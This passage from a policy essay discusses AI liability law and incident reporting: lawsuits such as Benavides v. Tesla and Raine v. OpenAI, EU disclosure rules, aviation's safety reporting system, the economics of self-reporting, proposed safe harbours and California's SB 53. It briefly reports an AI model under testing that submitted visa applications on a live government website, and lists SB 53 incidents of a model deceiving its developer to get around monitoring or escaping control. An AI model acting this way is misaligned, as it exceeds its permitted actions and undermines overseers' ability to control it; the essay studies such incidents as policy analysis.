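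Reputation also protects customers better than it protects strangers. Share prices fall sharply when a company cheats its customers or investors, but only mildly when it pollutes or otherwise hurts people it does no business with. A parent who reads about a lawsuit may stop a child from using a chatbot. But someone whose bank is attacked by a criminal using an AI model never chose the model and cannot avoid it, and the model's customers may not care. Even customers have no better alternative if every company in a market faces the same accusation. Jacob and Shapira call the evidence for the benefits of reputation only suggestive and treat it as one consideration among several.

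Goeschl and Pfrommer also prefer a negligence rule in some circumstances, but for a nearly opposite reason. They want a careful user to pay nothing, so that more people try the technology and everyone learns from the results. Jacob and Shapira want courts to examine each accident closely, and they think the publicity may hurt a careless defendant more than paying damages would. The two arguments are hard to combine. In Goeschl and Pfrommer's model, every early user takes due care, so victims could not win a lawsuit and few lawyers would take their cases. Even with many people using the technology, there would be little legal discovery. And if companies feared bad publicity enough to stay out of the market, the early use that Goeschl and Pfrommer hope for might never happen.

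### What organisations learn from being sued

Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues in *Introspection Through Litigation* (2015) that organisations can also learn valuable facts about their own conduct from the suits against them. She compared hospitals with police departments and, according to a review of her article on the legal website Jotwell, found that hospitals almost always tried to draw general lessons from lawsuits, while few police departments did.

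In a *New York Times* article, Schwartz (2013) explained what hospitals learned from patients' lawsuits. Some suits exposed errors that staff had failed to report. A cluster of claims could point to a dangerous procedure or a weak department, and discovery added detail. The files of finished cases made good teaching material. Claims are a poor sample of what goes wrong because few injured patients sue, and the sum a patient wins may have little to do with the merits of the case. Hospitals told her that they knew this and allowed for it.

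Police departments show that being sued does not always make an organisation careful. Officials can weigh the cost of misconduct only if they know about the suits, and Schwartz found in *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* that they rarely had much useful information about them. Some departments systematically ignored the information in the suits. The few that tracked their lawsuits learned of misconduct they had missed, and found the evidence from discovery and trial fuller than their own internal reports.

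Schwartz identifies an incentive to learn as one of the conditions for this kind of self-examination. An AI company has some incentive, since the same fault may produce more claims. But its lawyers will see the evidence first, and they may want as few employees as possible to discuss it in writing while the case is open. If the engineers who train the next model never read the file, the company can pay the claim without learning from the failure.

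### Three lawsuits over AI systems

*Benavides v. Tesla* went to a verdict. In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked car. Neither was a Tesla customer. The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had designed Autopilot badly and misled drivers about what it could do, while Tesla blamed the driver.

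A central dispute was over the car's detailed record of the crash, which Tesla said it could not find. An expert working for the plaintiffs recovered the record from the car's own computer, along with signs that the car had sent Tesla a copy within minutes of the collision. Tesla denied hiding it on purpose. The company had held the evidence, as AI companies generally do, and the record reached court only because a determined opponent had access to the hardware.

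On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and the driver 67 per cent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The jury found that the design and warnings were defective and contributed to the harm. Because a jury does not write a technical report, an engineer would have to work out from the testimony which part of the software to change.

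*Garcia v. Character Technologies* ended before a court determined whether the plaintiff's allegations were true. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on the company's companion chatbot, which she said was designed to hold children's attention without adequate safeguards. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the claims to go forward and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that they were.

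In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle but did not publish the terms. No jury heard the case, and the public never saw sworn testimony about how the company had tested its product on teenagers or what its staff had known. The public did read the messages quoted in the complaint. In October 2025, while the suit was still open, the company announced that it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators and legislators were also pressing it by then, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed.

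Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in a California state court in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family before his death that April. They later added a claim that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on conversations about self-harm. The most striking evidence came from chats that the parents found on their son's phone before discovery began.

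OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than a hundred times, that he had broken the terms of use, and that the complaint quoted the chats selectively. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, which protects Adam's privacy but prevents outsiders from checking either side's account. By the end of 2025, no court had decided which account was right. Discovery can also be hard on victims' families. OpenAI's lawyers asked Adam's family for a list of everyone who had attended his memorial service.

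Of the three cases, only *Benavides* put the company's own data in front of a jury, six years after the crash. In the two chatbot cases, the public learned mainly from evidence the families already had. A victim whose evidence was not on a phone at home, or who did not know that an AI system was involved, would have had much less to put in a complaint.

### What settlements and sealed records keep closed

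Most lawsuits settle, and Jacob and Shapira report that most settlements are confidential. Defendants will pay extra for silence, and plaintiffs can use this to get a better offer. This is another case of the informational externality, because secrecy benefits both sides but harms people who might have avoided the product or recognised their own injury if they had known.

Tesla had settled an earlier Autopilot case in this way. In April 2024, on the eve of the trial, it reached an agreement with the family of Walter Huang, an engineer killed in a 2018 crash in California, and asked the court to keep the amount secret. Much was known about the crash anyway, because the National Transportation Safety Board had investigated it and published a report. No public body routinely investigates chatbot failures and publishes its findings.

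Jacob and Shapira consider secret settlements less damaging than protective orders, which restrict who may see the documents that the parties exchange, because journalists can still search the public file of a case that settled late. They consider compulsory arbitration worse than either. If customers must take their complaints to a private arbitrator, there may be no public file, and reporters can't count how many people have sued the same company over the same thing, which is one of their usual methods. Jacob and Shapira propose that any move to compulsory arbitration should come with a public database of complaints and decisions.

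They suggest that courts release the basic details of secret settlements once a company has faced a certain number of claims over the same defect. They prefer this to banning secret settlements, because companies might respond to a ban by settling before anyone filed a suit, and the public would then know even less. Suppose four families have each settled secretly with the maker of a child's car seat. When a fifth family sues over the same defect, the court would release the basic details of the earlier cases. The right number would depend on how often companies in that industry usually face claims. If the rule applied to chatbots, a family would learn that others had already complained of the same behaviour. But someone would have to decide when two complaints about a general-purpose model concern the same defect, which is much harder to judge than it is for a car seat buckle.

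Documents can also help the defendant. Kierans and colleagues argue that openness lowers a developer's exposure to liability, because thorough safety records make it easier to show that the developer took reasonable care. This is plausible for a company whose records show that it acted on every warning. Records showing that managers released a product despite employees' warnings would increase its exposure, and a company cannot be sure in advance which kind of records it will produce.

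### Evidence under the new European rules

American discovery is unusually broad. In most of Europe, an injured person has much less power to make a company hand over its documents, which is a serious handicap when the evidence is on the company's servers. The EU considered a separate AI liability directive, but Kierans and colleagues note that it abandoned the proposal in early 2025. The main EU-wide change is therefore the 2024 Product Liability Directive.

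Liability under the directive is strict, subject to defences such as the one for development risks, but the claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. Under Article 9, once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must, on request, order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order may cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court must take account of trade secrets. The court may also require the company to present the evidence in a form that people can understand, which could matter when it consists of a large volume of model logs. The company can ask for evidence from the claimant on similar terms.

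Article 10 adds presumptions, which the court must accept unless the company disproves them. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company failed to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

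A further presumption covers cases that are too technical to prove. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, but shows that the product was likely defective or likely caused the damage, the court presumes whichever of the two the claimant could not prove. A person hurt by an AI system would not have to explain what happened inside the model.

The presumptions help victims get compensation but may be less effective at bringing out facts. A company that refuses to hand over its logs is presumed to have sold a defective product, and it may accept that presumption if the logs would damage it more than losing one case. The victim then receives the money, but the cause of the failure stays hidden. Jacob and Shapira's objection to strict liability also applies, since the court need not ask whether the company behaved worse than its competitors, although it will often have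 to examine the design. Member states must, however, publish the final judgments of their appeal and supreme courts in these cases.

Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data they did not use for work. If an AI agent deleted a hospital's records, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital would have to rely on its contract or on national law.

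### Harm too large to pay for

Ordinary damages cannot deter a disaster so large that no company or insurer could pay for it. Nuclear power already has this problem. Kierans and colleagues describe the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it, so that victims can be paid quickly. The damage from an accident could far exceed that cap.

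In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts treat the development of the most advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, subject to strict liability. If a system caused a smaller harm that indicated a risk of an uninsurable one, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk, even if nobody had acted maliciously or recklessly. Developers would also have to carry liability insurance.

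Suppose a company's system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected cost is $10 million, but the company would go bankrupt long before it paid for the disaster, so it has little financial reason to care. Suppose the same weakness also has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a minor failure that does $1 million of harm. Punitive damages of $1 billion for the minor failure would give the company the same expected cost of $10 million, and so a reason to fix the weakness before either event. Weil would reserve the largest awards for cases where precautions against the small harm would also do the most to prevent the large one.

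The proposal treats a failure as evidence about the next one, as engineers did with the Comet. It also depends on numbers that nobody has. If the chance of disaster were one in ten million, the right award in the example would be $100 million, and a court would have no reliable way to choose between that award and the original one. Existing law is also an obstacle, because American courts normally award punitive damages only for serious misconduct. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is a thousand times the compensation. Legislation might overcome some of these problems.

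Large awards would also increase what companies pay to keep failures secret. A company facing a possible billion-dollar judgment over a million-dollar injury could offer the victim far more than a million dollars to settle confidentially. It would still have paid for its risk, as Weil intends, but other developers would not hear about the weakness that led to the injury.

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, wants less reliance on the courts. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) considers tort liability (liability for civil wrongs such as negligence) inadequate for governing AI while the technology is changing so fast, though he does not reject it outright. He notes that developers update their models almost weekly, and he expects any given ability to become about ten times cheaper within a year or so, which would make it available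 to many more people. Software can also be copied without limit, so one harmful use can spread quickly.

Lawsuits may be too slow to guide developers. The *Benavides* jury reached its verdict in 2025 on a 2019 crash, and appeals come after that. If a case about a language model took six years, the developer would probably have withdrawn the model by the time of the verdict. The verdict could still teach something general, such as how much warning users need, but it would come too late to help anyone repair that model. Ball also thinks the important precautions need continual work by the developer, including monitoring for illicit use and defending models against attempts to bypass their safeguards. He adds that companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety research directly with one another, so they need an intermediary.

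Ball's alternative is for private bodies, authorised and supervised by government, to certify developers who meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability when their customers misused their models. Joining would be voluntary, and developers who stayed out would remain under the ordinary law. The certifying bodies would compete with one another, so Ball includes safeguards against their lowering standards to attract developers.

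The protection would apply to compensation as well as penalties. Someone defrauded with the help of a certified company's model could still sue the fraudster, if he could be found and had money, but could not recover from the developer for the misuse. The victim would also lose the chance to demand the developer's logs through a lawsuit. A certifier with regular access might notice a weakness years before a court did, but it would lack a plaintiff's motive to keep investigating and would depend on developers choosing to join.

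Kierans and colleagues take the opposite view of misuse. They think AI companies should remain responsible for what others do with their systems, just as the operator of a nuclear plant remains liable for harm done by outsiders if it failed to provide adequate security. The parties may also dispute what counts as misuse. In *Raine*, OpenAI attributed the boy's death partly to his misuse of ChatGPT, while his parents say it was working as OpenAI designed it. Under a safe harbour like Ball's, a court might have to settle that dispute before the family could obtain any evidence about the design.

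## The case for protecting those who report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly on that part of the approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

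A lawsuit could not have spread the warning, because the United flight landed safely and nobody had a claim. The warning existed only because the crew chose to admit a mistake. Supporters of protecting people who report want more of them to make that choice, and they think the law can encourage it by preventing a report from being used against the person who wrote it. American law offers several such protections, but most cover less than people suppose.

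### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The FAA started a national reporting programme in May 1975 and offered leniency to pilots who used it. Pilots were wary of confessing to the FAA because it writes the aviation rules and can suspend their licences, so it asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA does aeronautical research, so its staff could understand the reports, and it has no power to punish anyone for breaking aviation rules. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and is open to pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

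The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date, return it to the reporter and keep no copy. Before adding a report to the public database, they remove the names of people and airlines and any other details that might identify someone. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can deal with it, without naming the reporter.

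Suppose a pilot climbs above the height that a controller assigned, and the FAA learns of it from radar. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the returned strip proves that the pilot reported the mistake within ten days of making it or becoming aware of it. The FAA's advisory circular on the programme also requires that the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. In addition, the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. A separate regulation stops the FAA from using the report itself as evidence unless it concerns an accident or a crime. NASA sends those reports to the authorities with the names still attached.

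NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, including about 100,000 a year in recent years. Many arrive through airlines' own reporting schemes. The totals are evidence that people use the system, but they don't measure how often mistakes happen or how many reporters would have stayed silent without the waiver. Some pilots surely file a report mainly to get the receipt. That matters little if the report is accurate, since a description of a confusing runway sign is equally useful whatever the pilot's motive.

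The system excludes accidents, which limits its value as a model for AI. It handles mainly near misses and small violations, which seldom give anyone a claim for compensation, so NASA and the FAA never had to decide whether a lesson justified leaving a victim unpaid. A similar waiver for an AI agent that a technician stopped before it did any harm would deprive no one of compensation. Extending the waiver to an agent that had already deleted a hospital's records would be a much larger step, and aviation offers no precedent for it.

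### What the accident board can tell a jury

When an aircraft does crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates, states the probable cause and recommends changes. A federal statute forbids using any part of the Board's report in a suit for damages arising from the crash. The Board's regulations interpret this ban as covering only the report that contains the Board's conclusions, not the factual reports its investigators write. Either side in a lawsuit may therefore use the investigators' measurements of the wreckage, their account of the maintenance history and their readings from the flight data recorder. Investigators may testify about what they found but may not give an opinion on the cause.

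The Board relies on the companies it investigates for engineers who know the aircraft. Manufacturers and airlines can join an investigation, but the Board excludes their lawyers and insurers and anyone representing the victims. If the Board's conclusion could decide a large lawsuit, those engineers would be under much greater pressure to defend their employers. Using the conclusion that way could also be unfair to the companies, because the Board does not follow a court's rules of evidence and they cannot cross-examine its members.

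The rule can keep jurors from seeing a conclusion that anyone else can read. The Board blamed Walter Huang's fatal crash in 2018 on both the limits of Tesla's Autopilot and his own distraction. If his family's suit had gone to trial, the jurors could have seen data on the car's speed and steering but not that conclusion, and the family would have had to pay an expert to establish the cause again. But the family would have started with facts gathered at public expense, which the families in the chatbot cases did not have.

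Copying this rule for AI would make little sense without a body like the Board. The rule is tolerable for victims because a public body has already gathered the evidence and released most of it. If an AI company investigated itself and the law kept its conclusions out of court, victims might be left without the facts as well.

### Repairs and Rule 407

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a company makes a product safer after an injury, the injured person cannot use the change to prove that the company was negligent, that the product was defective or that it needed a warning. The committee that drafted the rule argued that an improvement is not an admission of fault, and quoted an English judge's remark that the law does not suppose that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". It also argued that companies might put off repairs if a jury could hold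 the repairs against them.

Under Rule 407, Megan Garcia could not have used Character Technologies' later restrictions on users under 18 to prove to a federal jury that the chatbot was defective when her son used it. But the court could have let her use them for another purpose, such as rebutting a claim by the company that it had no practical way to restrict younger users.

The rule is less helpful to a company that wants to write down what went wrong. It covers the measure a company takes, but most federal courts that have considered the question do not extend it to the investigation that led to the measure. A jury might therefore see the memo explaining why a safety filter failed, even though it could not hear about the new filter. The rule also governs only what a jury hears, so opposing lawyers can still learn about the repair through discovery.

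California has a similar rule, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule does not apply to strict product liability. The court doubted that a manufacturer with many customers would leave a defect in place, and risk more injuries and lawsuits, merely to keep one jury from hearing about the repair. The Raines are suing OpenAI in a California court, so they may be able to use later changes to ChatGPT as evidence for any strict liability claim.

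The court's reasoning is persuasive for AI companies, which can update a model for every user at once and would face more claims if they left a fault in place. They probably need little encouragement to repair one that keeps hurting people. But they can make the repair without explaining it, and other developers need the explanation to avoid the same fault. If the law is to protect anything, it has more reason to protect the explanation than the repair.

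### The price of a confession

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell of Harvard worked out how much leniency people need in order to report their own violations. They showed that a regulator can offer this leniency while barely weakening the deterrent against committing violations.

Suppose a company that breaks a safety rule has a 25 per cent chance of being found out and would then pay a fine of 20. If it stays silent, it expects to pay 0.25 × 20 = 5. If the regulator charges only 4.90 to any company that reports its own violation, reporting is slightly cheaper than silence, so the company reports.

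The discount hardly affects the earlier decision to break the rule. A company that would save 6 by breaking it does so with or without the discount, and one that would save 4 obeys either way. Only a company that would save between 4.90 and 5 decides differently. In general, if p is the chance of detection and s is the fine, the regulator charges companies that report themselves slightly less than p × s. Companies then face almost the same expected penalty as before, and the regulator hears about every violation.

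Without the discount, the regulator would have caught 25 of 100 violators and collected 500. With the discount, it receives 100 reports and collects 490. Kaplow and Shavell identify two further benefits. The regulator no longer has to spend money tracking down those who report, and a company that dislikes risk exchanges a one-in-four chance of a heavy fine for a modest but certain one.

The result depends on the penalty that those who stay silent can expect. If the regulator responded to the reports by dismissing half its investigators, and the chance of detection fell to 12.5 per cent, the expected cost of silence would be only 2.50, and nobody would pay 4.90 to report.

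It also assumes that every violator has the same chance of being caught. The table shows what happens if that chance varies and the regulator charges all reporters 4.90 because it cannot tell the companies apart.

| Chance of detection | Expected fine if silent | Cheaper choice | Expected penalty for breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 1 | Silence | 1 |
| 25 per cent | 5 | Report | 4.90 |
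| 60 per cent | 12 | Report | 4.90 |

The company most likely to be caught gets the largest discount, while the company with the best-hidden violation still doesn't report it. The regulator could get that company to report by charging less than 1, but then every other company could also break the rule for less than 1. This is a problem for AI, where reports would be most valuable for the failures that outsiders are least likely to discover.

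The company must also know that it has broken the rule. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it has, and an internal audit to find out would cost 1. Without the audit, it expects to pay half of 5, or 2.50. If it runs the audit and reports any violation, it expects to pay 1 plus half of 4.90, or 3.45, so it skips the audit. The charge for reporters would have to fall below 3 to make the audit worthwhile, and a cut of that size would noticeably weaken deterrence.

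Finally, the fine must be the only thing at stake. A report may also lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers. Wei and Heim note that insurers could use incident reports to estimate risk, so a company that reports might also expect a higher premium. If these costs came to 10 and staying silent cost only 5, the company would stay silent even if the fine for reporting were waived completely.

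Kaplow and Shavell's argument rests on cheaper enforcement and lower risk, not on what other companies learn from reports. Counting the value of those lessons would justify a lower fine for those who report, provided that the extra reports prevented more harm than the extra violations caused. The aviation system doesn't fine reporters at all. This sacrifices little deterrence because the system excludes deliberate violations, and a fine does little to deter slips such as misreading an altimeter.

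### When a company reports itself

NASA's system protects individuals. The FAA has a separate programme for airlines and other companies that disclose their own violations, which is a closer parallel to an AI company reporting its own failure. The company must report the violation before the FAA learns of it from another source, stop it immediately and make a lasting fix that satisfies the FAA. In return, it receives a letter instead of a fine. The FAA knows who is reporting, so it can check whether the company has done what it promised.

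In March 2007, Southwest Airlines used the programme to disclose that it had missed compulsory inspections of 46 Boeing 737s for fatigue cracks in the fuselage, the kind of damage that had destroyed the Comets. The programme required it to ground the aircraft until it had inspected them. Southwest kept flying them for more than a week, on 1,451 flights by the FAA's count, and the FAA's supervising inspector allowed this. Six of the aircraft turned out to have cracks. The public learned of this because two other FAA inspectors went to Congress. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in 2008, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million the following year.

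Critics of safe harbours worry that companies will use reports this way, confessing and keeping their protection while changing nothing. In Southwest's case, the written conditions were sound but the official responsible did not enforce them, so better conditions would not have helped. Protection for the two inspectors might have encouraged them to speak sooner.

This suggests that AI policy should protect employees as well as companies. Like a pilot, an engineer who notices a dangerous fault has first-hand knowledge and a career to lose. In its comments on a draft report by a California working group on frontier AI, the legal research institute LawAI said the law should protect people who disclose risks to public safety even when no law or company policy has been broken. California law already protected people who reported illegal conduct, but many dangerous AI failures may break no rule,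 so an engineer who correctly reported a danger could still be unprotected. LawAI also recommended a clear reporting process or a hotline.

### Safe harbours proposed for AI

*AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, calls ordinary liability a stick and immunity a carrot, which governments could offer to companies that accept outside audits and disclose how they work. ARI says immunity encourages openness "in principle". Proposals for AI differ in how much immunity they offer and what companies must do to get it.

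IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours against legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. This could mean protecting a company only from claims over submitting a report, such as a claim that it revealed a partner's secrets, or also from liability for the failure it reported. The narrower protection would take almost nothing from victims, but it would not reassure a company that feared a lawsuit over the failure.

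IAPS, a policy research institute, suggests that a voluntary scheme use something like a deposit. Developers would pay money before joining and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. The deposit gives a company a financial reason to report without limiting anyone's right to sue. But someone has to judge whether the company is acting in good faith, and a developer with a lot to hide could decline to join.

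In September 2026, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommended that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. It also recommended that they require reports of near misses and of incidents during training and internal use, order independent investigations of serious cases, specify which data developers must keep, make it easier to trace an AI agent to whoever runs it, and check that developers carry out repairs and share the lessons.

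These other proposals would provide much of what Kaplow and Shavell assume. If investigators can trace an agent and examine logs that the developer was required to keep, they are more likely to catch a developer that stays silent, and they can check whether a report is complete. A safe harbour on its own would leave the regulator relying on the developer's account of its own failure.

A pilot scheme is a sensible way to begin, because no one knows much about how AI companies would respond. Its results could be hard to interpret, since a rise in reports might mean that companies had become more candid or that they had more failures to report. Comparing companies' reports with what outsiders discovered on their own would help. If outsiders kept finding serious incidents that companies had not reported, the safe harbour would not be working.

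California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. Like Ball's scheme, it would therefore have affected compensation as well as penalties. The defence depended on certification rather than disclosure, so a developer would have had to report failures only to the extent its certifier required. Bills often change before they become law, so the introduced text does not show whether developers in California have this protection.

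LawAI objects to safe harbours that limit tort liability, calling them "a risky bet" while nobody knows how large the risks from AI are or which precautions work well. A legislature that grants such protection has to specify which precautions a developer must take to qualify. If it chooses the wrong ones, victims lose their claims and developers have less reason to look for better precautions. This is a strong argument against limiting victims' compensation when a developer is certified. It is a weaker argument against waiving a fine for a company that reports a near miss, because a near miss leaves no victims to compensate.

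### The White House changes its approach

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). The task force's head, Jay Clayton, who is also the director of national intelligence, said, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026).

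The task force took a more lenient approach when it met at the White House on 12 November. Officials urged government agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an article in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News that relayed a Bloomberg report. An unnamed official said the agencies' existing standards for taking action might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), gives the same account and specifies that the limits would apply to action by regulators.

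It is less clear which companies would benefit. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the task force discussed how to let providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed, and quotes the task force on organisations that had "reasonable protections in place" until recently. On that account, the relief would cover a bank that an AI agent broke into, but might not cover the agent's developer.

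The victim of an attack and the developer of the agent that carried it out have different claims to leniency. A bank with sensible defences may have done nothing wrong, and a fine would punish it for being attacked. The developer is responsible for its agent, so the only reasons to waive its fine are what others can learn from its report and the damage that an early warning prevents.

None of these accounts describes any protection from private lawsuits. Agencies can decide not to bring cases, but customers, shareholders and strangers can still sue, and the agencies' decisions do not bind state governments. Congress could go further. Its Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies some protection from lawsuits over sharing information about digital threats, though not from lawsuits over the harm a breach causes. CNA reports that the act was due to expire in December 2026.

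The task force's proposal therefore preserves victims' claims, but it also leaves companies with one of their main reasons to stay silent. McGregor thinks companies fear what an opposing lawyer would do with a candid report, and a regulator's promise does not change that. The proposal may work better for companies such as banks, which answer to several regulators and may fear a fine more than a lawsuit.

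A limit on fines must also be reserved for companies that report, or it gives them no reason to come forward. If the agencies in the earlier example capped the fine at 8 for everyone, whether or not they reported, a violator with a 25 per cent chance of being caught would expect to pay only 2 for staying silent. Deterrence would fall by more than half, and a charge of 4.90 would no longer attract any reports.

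Opposition to limits on cyber liability was already forming. On 13 November, *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, from the privacy group EPIC, attacked a separate telecommunications security bill proposed by several senators. The bill would limit both liability and the power of states to enforce the law against large technology companies. EPIC argues that this is the wrong moment to relax the rules because AI systems are rapidly finding new weaknesses in old software. The task force concludes from the same trend that companies need relief. Both could be partly right, since a company cannot fix every weakness at once but may neglect the ones it could fix if it faces no consequences for doing so.

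### Keeping reports from victims

Confidentiality is a more serious problem for AI than for aviation. Passengers know when their aircraft has crashed, but the victim of an AI failure may not know that AI was involved. If the only record is a confidential report to a regulator, the victim still has the right to sue but has no way to learn that there are grounds for a claim.

Supporters of protection can answer that the law should protect the report but not the facts in it, as the accident board's rule does. A company could send the victim a notice saying what happened, when, and which system was involved, and send its analysis of the cause to the regulator in confidence. The victim's lawyers could still demand the logs. They would lose only the company's explanation, which it might never have written down without the protection.

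Facts and analysis would sometimes be hard to separate. "The filter was off" is a fact, and "we should have tested the filter" is analysis, but "we turned the filter off because customers complained" mixes the two, and a victim would badly want to see it. Companies would also be tempted to put damaging facts into the confidential report. A court could refuse to protect any fact that the company had not recorded elsewhere, although the judge would probably have to read the report to identify those facts.

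### A few companies instead of many pilots

NASA can hide one pilot's identity among hundreds of thousands of others. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and a report of an unusual failure would often identify the developer even without its name. The regulator could wait and publish several reports together, but other developers would learn of the weakness later. Because a reporting system cannot promise these companies anonymity, it probably has to protect them by limiting how others can use their reports.

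Some of aviation's conditions would also work badly for AI. Requiring that a failure be inadvertent would exclude very little, because companies almost never intend their AI agents to fail, even when they ignore an obvious precaution. It would be better to exclude failures that the company knew were likely and did nothing to prevent. The five-year limit would exclude too much, because a pilot may need the waiver once in a career, while a company running a million agents could use it up in a week. A regulator could instead protect the first report of each kind of weakness, and withdraw the protection if the same weakness caused another failure after the company had had time to fix it.

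With so few companies, though, a regulator could put inspectors in each one, which would be impossible with every pilot, and could read every report carefully. Closer inspection would also reduce the need for leniency. If the chance of detection rose from 25 to 60 per cent, the expected fine for silence would rise from 5 to 12, and the regulator could fine companies that report almost 12 and still expect them to come forward.

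## The case for compulsory reporting

Suppose ten companies sell similar AI agents that all have the same weakness. One company discovers the weakness when its own agent fails, and repairs the agent. Telling the other nine would cost it 5 in legal fees and lost customers, and would save each of them an expected loss of 2, or 18 in total. Since the company would gain nothing from reporting, it keeps quiet, as any of the others would in its place.

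If the law required whichever company found the weakness to report it, each of the ten would have a one-in-ten chance of losing 5 and a nine-in-ten chance of saving 2, for an expected gain of 1.3. A company could therefore sensibly ask for a law that requires reports while volunteering none itself. It would still be tempted to stay silent when it found a weakness, so the law needs a penalty for not reporting.

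The example leaves out the customers and strangers whom the other nine agents might harm. Counting them strengthens the case for a report but gives the company no more reason to write one. A legislature can change that with a safe harbour, which reduces the legal risk of reporting, with compulsory reporting, which penalises companies that stay silent, or with both.

### The evidence dilemma

Legislators need information about failures too. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. According to the report, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws.

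Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks what they say. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) first set out this approach for the state's governor. Several contributors and advisers to the Carnegie report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives California's incident reports, so its authors know the law well but are not detached from it.

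The economic case for early use assumes that people find out what went wrong. Compulsory reporting would provide that information. But it eases the dilemma only if small failures tend to come before large ones and the law requires the small ones to be reported, because a rule that covered only disasters would give legislators evidence too late.

### What the rules require

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its reporting duty applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws:

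- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

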